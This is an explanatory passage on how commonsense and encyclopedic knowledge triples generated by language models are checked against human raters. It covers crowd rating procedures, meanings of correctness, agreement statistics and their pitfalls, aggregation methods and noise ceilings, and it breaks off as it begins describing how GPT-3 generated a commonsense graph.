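# Checking Knowledge Generated by Language Models against Human Annotators

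## How generated knowledge is checked against people

Structured knowledge consists of small statements in a fixed form, which a computer can store, search and combine. The most common form is the triple: a subject, a relation, and an object or consequence. In the triple "X goes jogging; before that, X needed to put on running shoes", the subject is the jogging, the relation is "needed beforehand", and the object is putting on the shoes. Many triples make a knowledge base, or knowledge graph. Some knowledge bases hold encyclopedic facts, such as the birthplaces of composers. Others hold commonsense knowledge about everyday events, the properties of ordinary concepts (lions live in prides), or the customs of a country.

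For a long time, people wrote such statements by hand or wrote programs that extracted them from text. Language models now write them too, mainly because this is cheaper. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few examples at a time, including a version of the jogging triple, and had it continue the pattern. This produced 6.46 million commonsense triples at an estimated tenth of a cent each. A comparable collection by human writers, about a tenth of the size, had cost about six cents per triple. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted 38.4 million triples from a newer model, GPT-5.1, for $6,992, or about a fiftieth of a cent each.

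Checking the triples therefore now takes more work than writing them. Researchers ask people to check them because there is often nowhere to look them up. When Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the people, places and things in their knowledge base, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, the large public database that volunteers maintain.

### A crowd evaluation, step by step

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) clearly describe the procedure in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, and West and colleagues reused its main features. Hwang and colleagues introduced ATOMIC 2020, a commonsense graph of 1.33 million triples produced largely by crowd workers (people whom researchers hire through an online platform), and compared its accuracy with that of three older graphs.

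They first drew 3,000 triples at random from each graph. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) points out that nobody can read a whole graph of this size, so a sample is needed. If a share p of n randomly drawn triples passes, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which does not depend on the size of the graph as long as the sample is a small part of it. With 3,000 triples and a pass rate near 91%, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. Hu and colleagues had 200 triples judged by hand, with a pass rate near 95%, which gives a margin of about three points. Some researchers instead draw clusters, such as several triples about the same subject, because related triples cost less to judge than the same number of unrelated ones. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes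 this design. But triples about one subject may well be right or wrong together, in which case the simple formula understates the error.

Hwang and colleagues then replaced the label in each raw triple with a phrase, because an outsider would not understand labels such as "xWant" or "AtLocation". "xWant" became "as a result, PersonX wants", and "AtLocation" became "located or found at/in/on", so the rater sees something close to a sentence.

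The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who first took a paid test of six triples, some easy and some tricky. A worker passed by giving six acceptable answers, or five and a reasonable written defence of the sixth. The 173 workers who passed earned about $15 an hour.

The workers then rated triples in batches of five, with three workers rating each triple. The options were "always/often", "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never" and "invalid", the last for statements that make no sense. A worker could also decline to judge a triple whose concepts were too unfamiliar. Hwang and colleagues counted the first two options as "accept" and the other two as "reject", and took the majority. The acceptance rate is the share of triples that the majority accepts. For ATOMIC 2020 it was 91.3%, with 6.5% rejected and 2.2% left without a judgement. Researchers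 usually also report an agreement statistic, which measures how consistently the raters judged the same items.

The 91.3% figure is the share of sampled triples that most of the three workers thought held at least sometimes or were likely, which may differ from the share that are true. The result depends heavily on the question asked. ATOMIC 2020 includes uses for everyday objects, and some of its writers were told to think up resourceful but feasible ones, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Workers accepted only 82.3% of its triples about object use, compared with 96.3% for the similar relation in ConceptNet, an older and partly crowd-written graph. Hwang and colleagues suspect that workers marked the odd uses as farfetched because they were asked about truth or likelihood. The same triples might have passed if workers had been asked whether the object could be used that way.

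Some studies use a few annotators rather than a crowd. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write chains of everyday actions for five countries and recruited two native speakers per country to judge them. To catch careless raters, they hid five items with known answers in each batch and required raters to get four of them right. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026) had three people with research experience in the field judge 100 triples using only the cited passage, not their own knowledge. It used this small check to justify having a language model judge a further 1,000 triples. Using a model as the judge saves money, but Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, consider models unreliable as direct estimators of accuracy because they hallucinate and have gaps in their knowledge.

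### The factoid study of 2010

Crowd workers were rating machine-made knowledge before today's language models existed. In the 2000s, the people who built an extraction system typically judged a random sample of its output themselves, which was slow and open to bias. In *Evaluation of Commonsense Knowledge with Mechanical Turk*, Gordon, Van Durme and Schubert (2010) wanted to see whether crowd workers could do this instead, and how much evaluation $100 of Amazon credit would buy. Their system, KNEXT, parsed ordinary text and turned what the sentences implied into "factoids" such as "a philosopher may have a conviction".

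Workers received 20 factoids at a time and were paid five cents, later seven, for each batch. They rated whether each factoid was "a reasonably clear, entirely plausible, generic claim" and neither too specific nor too vague to be useful, choosing one of five answers from "I agree" through "I'm not sure" to "I disagree". The instructions gave "A song can be popular" as a good example. The bad examples were "A pig may fly", which is literally false, "A thing may seek a way", which is too vague, and a factoid placing a cocktail party at one named country club, which is too specific.

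Many of the ratings in the first round were inconsistent. Gordon and colleagues measured consistency with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Ratings from workers in India, who completed 60 of the first 100 batches, correlated with one another at 0.065. Ratings from the other workers, nearly all in the United States, correlated at 0.508. The researchers' own ratings had correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 in the past. The workers in India spent a median of 201.5 seconds on each batch, compared with 115.5 for the others, so they had not rushed. Gordon and colleagues thought the cause might be command of English or attentiveness but could not tell which, and they limited later rounds to workers in the United States.

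Some workers in those rounds also seemed to be using the scale backwards, and one wrote that she was unsure whether the statement she was supposed to agree with was positive or negative. Gordon and colleagues then tried a plainer question, "Do you agree this is a good statement of general knowledge?", and the average correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. They had also reversed the order of the answers and coloured them, so the plainer wording may explain only part of the increase. Workers favoured the ends of the scale and seldom chose "I'm not sure".

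The workers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.507 with those of one of the researchers, who rated 100 of the same factoids. Gordon and colleagues read their results as promising for cheap evaluation, which seems fair, but one of their safeguards calls for caution. They rejected submissions that correlated too weakly with other workers' answers. This removes people who click at random, but it would also remove a careful person who disagreed with the others, and it raises measured agreement in both cases.

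### Four meanings of "correct"

The factoid about the cocktail party at the country club was bad but not false. Most evaluations do not fully separate these two faults, because "correct" can mean at least four things.

A triple is *true* if it describes the world correctly, regardless of what anyone thinks. Truth is easiest to check for encyclopedic facts. Hu and colleagues compared each sampled triple with web pages and labelled it true if a source directly supported it, plausible if it was consistent with the sources but none of them stated it, implausible if it was inconsistent with them, and false if they contradicted it. In the human-judged sample, 94.5% of triples were labelled true, 2.5% plausible, 1% implausible and 2% false. This method works for facts such as a film's release date, but no web page can settle what X needed before going jogging.

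A triple is *plausible* if it makes sense and holds in at least some cases. (Hu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for claims that fit the evidence but lack direct support.) *Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge* (Chalier, Razniewski and Weikum, 2020) defines plausibility as validity for at least some instances of a concept, in some time, place or culture. "Lions drink milk" is therefore plausible, because cubs do. The paper separates plausibility from three other qualities: a property is typical if it holds for most instances (most lions eat meat), remarkable if it distinguishes the concept from related ones (lions live in prides and other big cats do not), and salient if most people would mention it unprompted. Everything typical is plausible, but not the other way round. In *Commonsense Knowledge Salience Evaluation with a Benchmark Dataset in E-commerce* (2022),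 "running requires shoes" and "running requires running shoes" are equally plausible, but people prefer the second. Strictly speaking, both are false, since some people run barefoot. The jogging triple is also false if "needed" is taken literally, but a rater can still sensibly mark it "sometimes/likely".

A statement is *widely believed* if most people in some population would agree with it, and the only way to find out is to ask them. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) likewise treats common sense as belief that a community shares. It uses ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, who said whether they agreed with each statement they saw and whether they thought most other people would. Of the people who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, though all of them expected most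 others to agree. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". A majority vote would accept both statements despite this difference in agreement. A widely believed statement can also be false. Many people think that the colour red enrages bulls, but the movement of the cape is what provokes them. A triple stating that red enrages bulls could still easily win a majority vote among three annotators.

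Finally, a statement may describe *what one group believes* or does but others do not. Tonga and colleagues stress that what is self-evident in one community can be strange or misleading in another. Their native raters judged separately whether a triple was correct (two real actions in the stated relation) and whether it was specific to the country. For the triples GPT-4o wrote in Arabic about Egypt, raters marked 82.8% correct but only 13.4% specific to Egypt. These figures are rough because there were only two raters per country, but that alone does not explain so large a gap. Reporting only correctness would have made the model look well informed about Egypt, even though most of what it wrote could apply almost anywhere.

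Crowd scales tend to combine these meanings. In the instructions that West and colleagues gave their workers, "sometimes/likely" covered statements that are sometimes true, true for some people, or likely true, so an accepted triple could be any of these. The rating is closest to a measure of how plausible the statement seemed to the workers who answered.

### Three comparisons

Researchers speak of "comparing a model with humans" for three different designs.

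In a side-by-side rating, the same raters judge generated and human-written triples on the same scale, to see whether they accept the generated ones as often. A study has to include both kinds because acceptance rates vary between studies. ATOMIC 2020 scored 91.3% with Hwang and colleagues, but 86.8% when West and colleagues had seven of its 23 relations rated again. The earlier rates for those seven average about 88%, so most of the drop probably comes from the choice of relations. In West and colleagues' own paper, the acceptance rate for GPT-3's output also differed by about five points between two rounds, which they attributed to different raters and different events.

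Matching against reference data requires no new ratings. Researchers count how many of the generated items appear in labels, norms or a knowledge base that people made earlier. This measures whether people had already written a statement down, which may have little to do with its quality. Hwang and colleagues looked for the triples of ATOMIC 2020 in ConceptNet, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and word endings, and found 9.3% of them. Workers accepted 91.3% of the same graph, so at least about 82% of the triples were acceptable to people but absent from ConceptNet. Differences in wording add to the problem. In *TripleGrader*, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) edited triples that four language models had extracted from texts, to make the triples agree with existing human-made benchmarks. Only 10% to 32% could stay as they were, and 53% to 71% needed correction, partly just to follow the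 benchmarks' naming conventions.

In the last design, the model has to predict how people will rate statements, often ones it did not write. Nguyen and colleagues gave their 4,407 statements to 35 models and treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. Across statements, the resulting commonsense scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43 at best, while the human scores had an internal reliability of 0.60. These results are evidence of how well a model predicts opinion, but not of the quality of the triples the same model would write, since it could do well at one task and badly at the other.

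These designs can also be combined. West and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 human judgements to predict which of GPT-3's triples raters would accept, and used it to remove the weakest. They then had raters judge the remaining triples alongside those from the human-written graph. Because the classifier was trained to predict raters' judgements, an accurate one will keep a false claim if raters believe it, such as the claim that the colour red angers bulls.

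## What agreement among raters does and does not show

An agreement statistic, such as the kappa that West and colleagues reported for GPT-3's triples, is evidence of *reliability*, meaning that other raters from the same pool would probably give the same answers. Readers often mistake it for a measure of *validity*, which is whether the answers capture what the researchers wanted to measure, such as whether a triple is true. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note that agreement alone cannot prove labels valid, although poor agreement can expose unclear guidelines or raters who use the categories differently.

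### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, researchers compare every pair and take the average. If two of three workers accept a triple and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that triple is 33%. Three people answering a yes-or-no question can never score below 33%, because at least two of them must give the same answer.

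Raters can also agree often without reading anything. If two raters each accept 90% of triples at random, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, and so agree on 82%. Many agreement statistics therefore have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement statistics divide the agreement beyond what random labelling would produce by the maximum possible agreement beyond that level. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance. Menzner and Leidner caution that nobody observes "chance" agreement. It is calculated from an assumption about how raters would assign labels if nothing about the items made them agree, and the common statistics differ mainly in that assumption.

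*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters and calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. If one accepts 95% of triples and the other 75%, the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 72.5%. *Fleiss' kappa* pools all the ratings, so it works with more than two ratings per item. In the same example, the pooled acceptance rate is 85%, and the expected agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Pooling suits crowd studies, where a different group of three workers may judge each triple.

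*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), which is the same general form rearranged. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as larger than others. On the four-option scale of Hwang and colleagues, for instance, "always/often" against "sometimes/likely" could count as a smaller disagreement than "always/often" against "farfetched/never". For yes-or-no labels with no missing ratings, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

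The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures agreement on numerical ratings, such as typicality on a scale from 1 to 7. It is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from differences between raters judging the same item. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected 8 to 20 ratings per item, describes the single-rater ICC as the expected correlation between two individual raters.

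### When raters accept nearly everything

All of these statistics depend on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters judge 100 triples and agree on 90. If they both accept 45, both reject 45, and each accept 5 of the 10 they disagree on, each rater accepts half of the triples. Expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If they instead both accept 85, both reject 5, and again each accept 5 of the other 10, each rater accepts 90%. Expected agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, although the raters still agree on 90 triples.

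The prevalence effect, also called the kappa paradox, matters a great deal for generated knowledge because acceptance rates near 90% are common.

Kappa can be zero or negative even when raters agree on most items. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged the vast majority of it correct. In some subsets one annotator chose the same label every time, and kappa was 0. Kappa is 0 whenever observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, and if one rater accepts everything and the other accepts 95%, both figures are 95%. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality on which raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

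Some statisticians prefer coefficients that stay high in such cases. For yes-or-no labels, Gwet's AC1 sets expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall acceptance rate, and PABAK sets it at 0.5. The table compares them on the two examples above and on two raters who accept 90% of items at random.

| | Half accepted | 90% accepted | 90% accepted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept / both reject / split | 45 / 45 / 10 | 85 / 5 / 10 | 81 / 1 / 18 |
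| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The last column is a serious problem for AC1 and PABAK. Both give respectable scores to raters who pay no attention to the triples.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the dispute behind these choices. Gwet objects that kappa's expected agreement treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items are much alike. Their reply seems the better guide here, because if nearly every triple is good, the raters have few differences to detect, and their agreement is weak evidence that they could detect a bad one.

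In the example, when half the triples are bad and one rater rejects a triple, the other also rejects it 90% of the time. When only 10% are bad, this falls to 50%. Kappa is lower because the rejections are less dependable. How much this matters depends on what the researchers want from the ratings. Both raters accept 90% of the triples in the second case, so they would report the same acceptance rate. But they agree poorly on which triples are bad, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove those triples or train a classifier to spot them.

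In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) coded how research papers describe their annotators. Two coders agreed on whether a paper gave the annotators' country of origin for 88.7% of 71 annotation tasks, yet alpha was −0.052. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative value to instability, because so few papers gave this information. That explanation is fair, but the percentage is misleading too. Both figures are exactly what would result if the coders disagreed on eight tasks and agreed on the other 63 that the country was missing.

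Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance, so that they cannot pick the most flattering one afterwards. They also recommend publishing the raw agreement, how common each label was, and at least one alternative coefficient. For a yes-or-no rating of triples, a report could state in one line how many triples both raters accepted, how many both rejected, and how many they disagreed on, which would let readers work out any of these numbers.

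### The usual verbal cut-offs

Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) to "almost perfect". Journals often expect a kappa of at least 0.6, according to *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021).

The scale has little justification. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child-care centres, points out that Landis and Koch themselves called it arbitrary. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) adds the common complaint that such guidelines ignore how often raters use each label. This matters in the example above, where the same 90% agreement counts as "substantial" on one set of triples and "moderate"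 on the other.

Other scales label the same kappa differently. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a comment on a laboratory study of kidney disease, describes a stricter scale by McHugh, which labels a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". McHugh argues that calling 61% agreement "substantial" is misleading because a 40% error rate would be serious in a clinical laboratory. But a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 80% agreement when labels are evenly split, not 61%, which weakens this argument. There may still be good reason to require higher agreement in a laboratory than in a survey.

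Wong and colleagues also think fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks and diverse crowds. They cite typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic. To see how much the raters matter, they had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label the emotions in the same videos of faces, collecting four million judgements. Kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.745 in Kuala Lumpur. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first two values are "slight" agreement and the third is "substantial". The videos and the rating form were the same, so the difference must come from the raters.

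Wong and colleagues propose having a second group, preferably a trusted one such as experts, rate the same items and comparing the two groups' levels of agreement. If the crowd agrees much less than the experts, its instructions may be unclear or its members less qualified. Much higher agreement is also suspicious, because the workers may have colluded or followed guidelines that were too simple. This takes more work than using a table to label an agreement score with an adjective, but researchers learn something about their own task.

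Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out agreement values. They reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. Studies in which people evaluate a model's output, which matter most here, gave less detail than studies that build a dataset.

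### The reliability of an average

Kappa, alpha and the single-rater ICC describe the reliability of individual ratings, but researchers usually use the mean or majority of several. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers should then also report the reliability of the combined rating. This *k-rater reliability* is the agreement one would find between two rounds of rating, each combining the answers of k new raters.

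For means, the calculation is simple. Think of each rating as a consistent score for the item (the average that an endless supply of raters from the same pool would give) plus that rater's individual error. Let V be the variance of the consistent scores across items, and E the variance of the individual errors. The reliability of a single rating is V / (V + E). Averaging k independent raters leaves V alone but shrinks the error variance to E/k, so the reliability of the mean is V / (V + E/k). Writing r for the reliability of one rating, this becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

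reliability of the mean of k ratings = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.40, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the mean of ten has 4 / 4.6 = 0.87. The gains shrink quickly, and it takes 14 raters in total to pass 0.90.

Wong and Paritosh tested this on WordSim-353, a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. They collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair from Mechanical Turk workers. Single ratings from the two rounds had a reliability of 0.574, while means of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to only two ratings per pair, closely predicted the reliability of means of up to 13 ratings. So researchers can run a small pilot with two ratings per item to estimate how many they will need.

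WordSim-353 would look mediocre if judged by the reliability of a single rater, but the mean scores that people use are very stable. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the mean scores, which describes the finished data. They leave open whether the usual reliability cut-offs should apply to combined ratings.

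The formula applies to means, but acceptance rates usually come from majority votes, for which Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula. Researchers can still measure the reliability of a majority vote by collecting two full sets of votes and computing kappa between the two sets of majorities. If each triple normally gets three votes, this requires six, though only for a random subset of the triples.

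### Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote works well when raters are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five raters this rises to 94%.

A majority vote counts a careless rater's label as much as a careful rater's. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative that estimates each rater's error rates along with the correct labels, without needing any known answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used this method to label how engaged people were in video clips, lists the steps. The method first guesses the correct label for each item from the raters' labels. It then compares each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error. Next, it uses those error rates to update the most likely labels, and it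 repeats the last two steps until it reaches a stopping point.

Separate rates for each kind of error are useful because some raters are lenient and others strict. Suppose two lenient raters each accept 95% of true triples and 80% of false ones, while a strict rater accepts 90% of true triples and 20% of false ones. The lenient raters accept a triple and the strict rater rejects it. Each lenient acceptance is weak evidence, because it is only about 1.2 times (0.95/0.80) as likely for a true triple as for a false one. The strict rater's rejection is eight times as likely for a false triple as for a true one. If half of all triples are true, this one has only about a 15% chance of being true, despite the two-to-one vote in its favor. If 90% are true, its chance is about 61%, and accepting it would be reasonable.

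*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested majority voting and Dawid-Skene on simulated raters who missed true cases more often than they flagged false ones. Two of the twelve raters were adversarial. With three raters per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points in another run, which had no adversarial raters and used errors that did not depend on the correct label.

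The Dawid-Skene model can also do worse than a simple vote. In one example in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), there are two types of item, and some workers are experts on only one of them. The model gives these workers most of the weight on both types and gets the other type wrong. Something similar could easily happen with a knowledge base that mixes cooking with car repair. The model also needs plenty of data. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), it has L(L − 1) error rates per worker for L labels, which often leads to overfitting on small datasets. That is two rates per worker for a yes-or-no question and twelve for the four-option scale of Hwang and colleagues.

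### Mistakes that raters share

These methods all rely on raters making different mistakes, which then cancel out. They cannot remove a mistake that most raters make, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to repeat it. If 80% of workers believe that the colour red enrages bulls, one worker accepts the false triple 80% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 89.6% of the time, and a majority of nine 98%.

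Dawid-Skene does not help when raters share a false belief, and may make things worse. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method's way of judging raters as "a popularity contest for labels", because it infers raters' accuracy from their agreement with their peers. Raters who share a false belief agree with one another, so the model rates them as accurate. A rater who knows better disagrees with the inferred "correct" labels, so the model gives that rater's labels less weight.

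The same problem affects averages. In the derivation of the Spearman-Brown formula, the consistent score was the average rating the whole pool of raters would give. That score can include an error the pool shares as well as the truth. The table shows the results for two cases, both again with a single-rater reliability of 0.40. In the first, all the variance in the consistent score comes from the truth. In the second, half comes from the truth and half from shared error unrelated to it.

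| Number of raters | Reliability in both cases | Correlation with truth, no shared error | Correlation with truth, half shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reliability is the same with or without shared error, so researchers cannot use agreement data from this pool, however much they collect, to determine whether the raters share an error. If they do, adding raters averages out the individual errors and slightly improves the correlation with the truth, but that correlation levels off at 0.71 while reliability keeps rising towards 1.

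A second pool of raters can sometimes reveal the problem. In the study of facial expressions by Wong and colleagues, raters agreed on "contentment" with a kappa of 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur. Agreement between the two cities was −0.03, effectively zero. Each group was fairly consistent, but the two applied the word to different faces. A researcher who had hired raters in only one city would have seen decent agreement and no sign of this difference. For "sadness", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest (0.47) was almost as high as within each city (0.51 and 0.52), which is much better evidence that the ratings hold beyond one group.

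But two pools of raters can also share a mistake, and many people in both cities may be wrong about bulls. To detect a shared mistake, researchers need evidence other than general opinion, such as reliable documents or the judgments of people who know the subject.

### The highest correlation a model can reach

Noise in human ratings also limits how well a model can appear to predict them. Suppose researchers correlate a model's scores X with human ratings Y. Each is a consistent part plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the consistent parts. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do add to the variance of each, which lowers the correlation. Reliability is the consistent share of the variance, so

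observed correlation = correlation of the consistent parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The correlation between the consistent parts cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, except by chance in a particular sample. This limit is called the *reliability ceiling* or noise ceiling.

If a model always gives the same score to the same item, its reliability is 1, and the ceiling on its correlation with human ratings is the square root of the human reliability. For raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.40, that is 0.63 with one rating per item, 0.82 with three and 0.93 with ten. Some models are also noisy, which lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studied judgments of whether images look authentic, trained ten copies of each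 network and used the correlation between their predictions as the model's reliability.

The ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. People sometimes compare the correlation with the reliability itself, which makes the model look closer to its limit than it is. The best model that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.43, and the human reliability was 0.60. The ceiling was therefore √0.60, or about 0.77, and the model reached about 56% of it, not 72%. Statistical tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator also have to allow for noise in the ratings of the people it is compared with.

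*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows how noisy ratings can be. Its model predicted from a picture how safe people would find a street. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, and that of the averaged ratings was 0.525, which implies about seven ratings per image. The highest correlation the model could be expected to reach with those averages was therefore 0.72 to 0.74 (the paper gives 0.737), and its actual correlation was 0.262. Disagreement among raters explains part of this low figure, but the model still reached only about 35% of the possible maximum.

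In many datasets, the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement vary from item to item. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling for such datasets. It is the square root of the share of variance in the item averages that remains after subtracting the estimated noise. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters of four existing datasets into halves, and the two numbers were close. In a film dataset, for example, the squared ceiling for one half of the raters was 0.734, and the correlation between the halves was 0.728.

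Cumlin also shows how the ceiling helps explain a poor result. One model's predictions of speech quality correlated with human ratings at 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with sudden bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling fell to 0.701. The ratings of those recordings were less reliable, and the model was also worse at predicting them.

Researchers estimate the ceiling from a limited sample, so it is not exact. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) warns that a model may occasionally score above the ceiling because of sampling noise.

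A more important limit is that the ceiling, like reliability, concerns the raters' common opinion and not the truth. For the ten raters in the table whose consistent score is half shared error, the ceiling for predicting their average is 0.93, and a model that reproduced their common opinion, errors included, could reach it. A perfectly accurate model would correlate with their average at only 0.66, so this test would rank it below the model that reproduced their errors.

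### How many ratings an item needs

Studies usually collect three to five ratings per item. Several recent simulations suggest that this is too few to tell which of two models better matches human judgements.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) had to use simulated ratings because hardly any public dataset has many items and many ratings per item. They fitted their simulator to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of online comments. They then created one model whose answers came from the same distribution as the human ones, and a second that was slightly worse. Since the first model was better by design, a good test should detect the difference.

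One study found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the human average) required at least 25 raters per item. Most studies collect far fewer than those 25,000 ratings. For a fixed total number of ratings, it could be worth rating fewer items and collecting as many as 100 ratings for each.

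The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on the metric. Mean absolute error uses the exact human average for each item, so it is affected by any noise in that average, which more ratings per item reduce. Another metric counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other. Small changes in the average often don't change which model is closer, so for this metric more items were more useful than more ratings per item.

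These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. But the same worker rates many items, and a harsh worker is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly sampled from real datasets that record who gave each rating, and compared picking raters separately for each item with keeping the same raters across items.

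Keeping the same raters made it harder to show that one model was better. On DICES, where 123 people each rated all 350 conversations for safety, the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100. On a dataset of toxic comments, whose raters worked in batches of 20 comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

These figures are rough guides. Pandita and colleagues tried at most 100 ratings per item, so the true optimum for DICES could be higher. Each toxic comment had only five real raters, so a simulated 20 includes the same people several times. For some metrics that use only the most common label, such as accuracy on the toxic comments, it was best to collect one rating per item and use the rest of the budget to cover more items. Both studies also looked mainly at offensive or unsafe language, and people may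 disagree more about that than about whether running requires shoes.

When researchers estimate the average share of raters who accept a triple, a fixed number of ratings gives the smallest random error if each rating goes to a different triple. If they use a majority vote instead, the acceptance rate also depends on the number of raters per triple. Suppose that 90% of triples are good and that each rater judges any triple correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The expected acceptance rate would be 74% with one rater per triple, 82% with a majority vote of three, and 88% with a majority vote of nine. Judging more triples would make each of these estimates more precise but would not bring it closer to 90%. Two studies that use different numbers of raters can therefore report different acceptance rates for equally good triples.

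## Studies that put generated and human-written commonsense before the same crowd

Acceptance rates from different studies are hard to compare, so the most useful evidence comes from side-by-side ratings. West and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2021 and concluded that their commonsense graph, generated by GPT-3, surpassed a human-written one in quantity, quality and diversity. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of the design, and most doubts about it also apply to newer work.

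### How GPT-3 wrote 6.5 million triples

West and colleagues based the new graph on ATOMIC 2020, keeping seven of its 23 relations, all about the causes and effects of everyday events: what X needed beforehand, what X intended, what X does as a result, how X feels, what X wants next, how others see X, and what might hinder the event.

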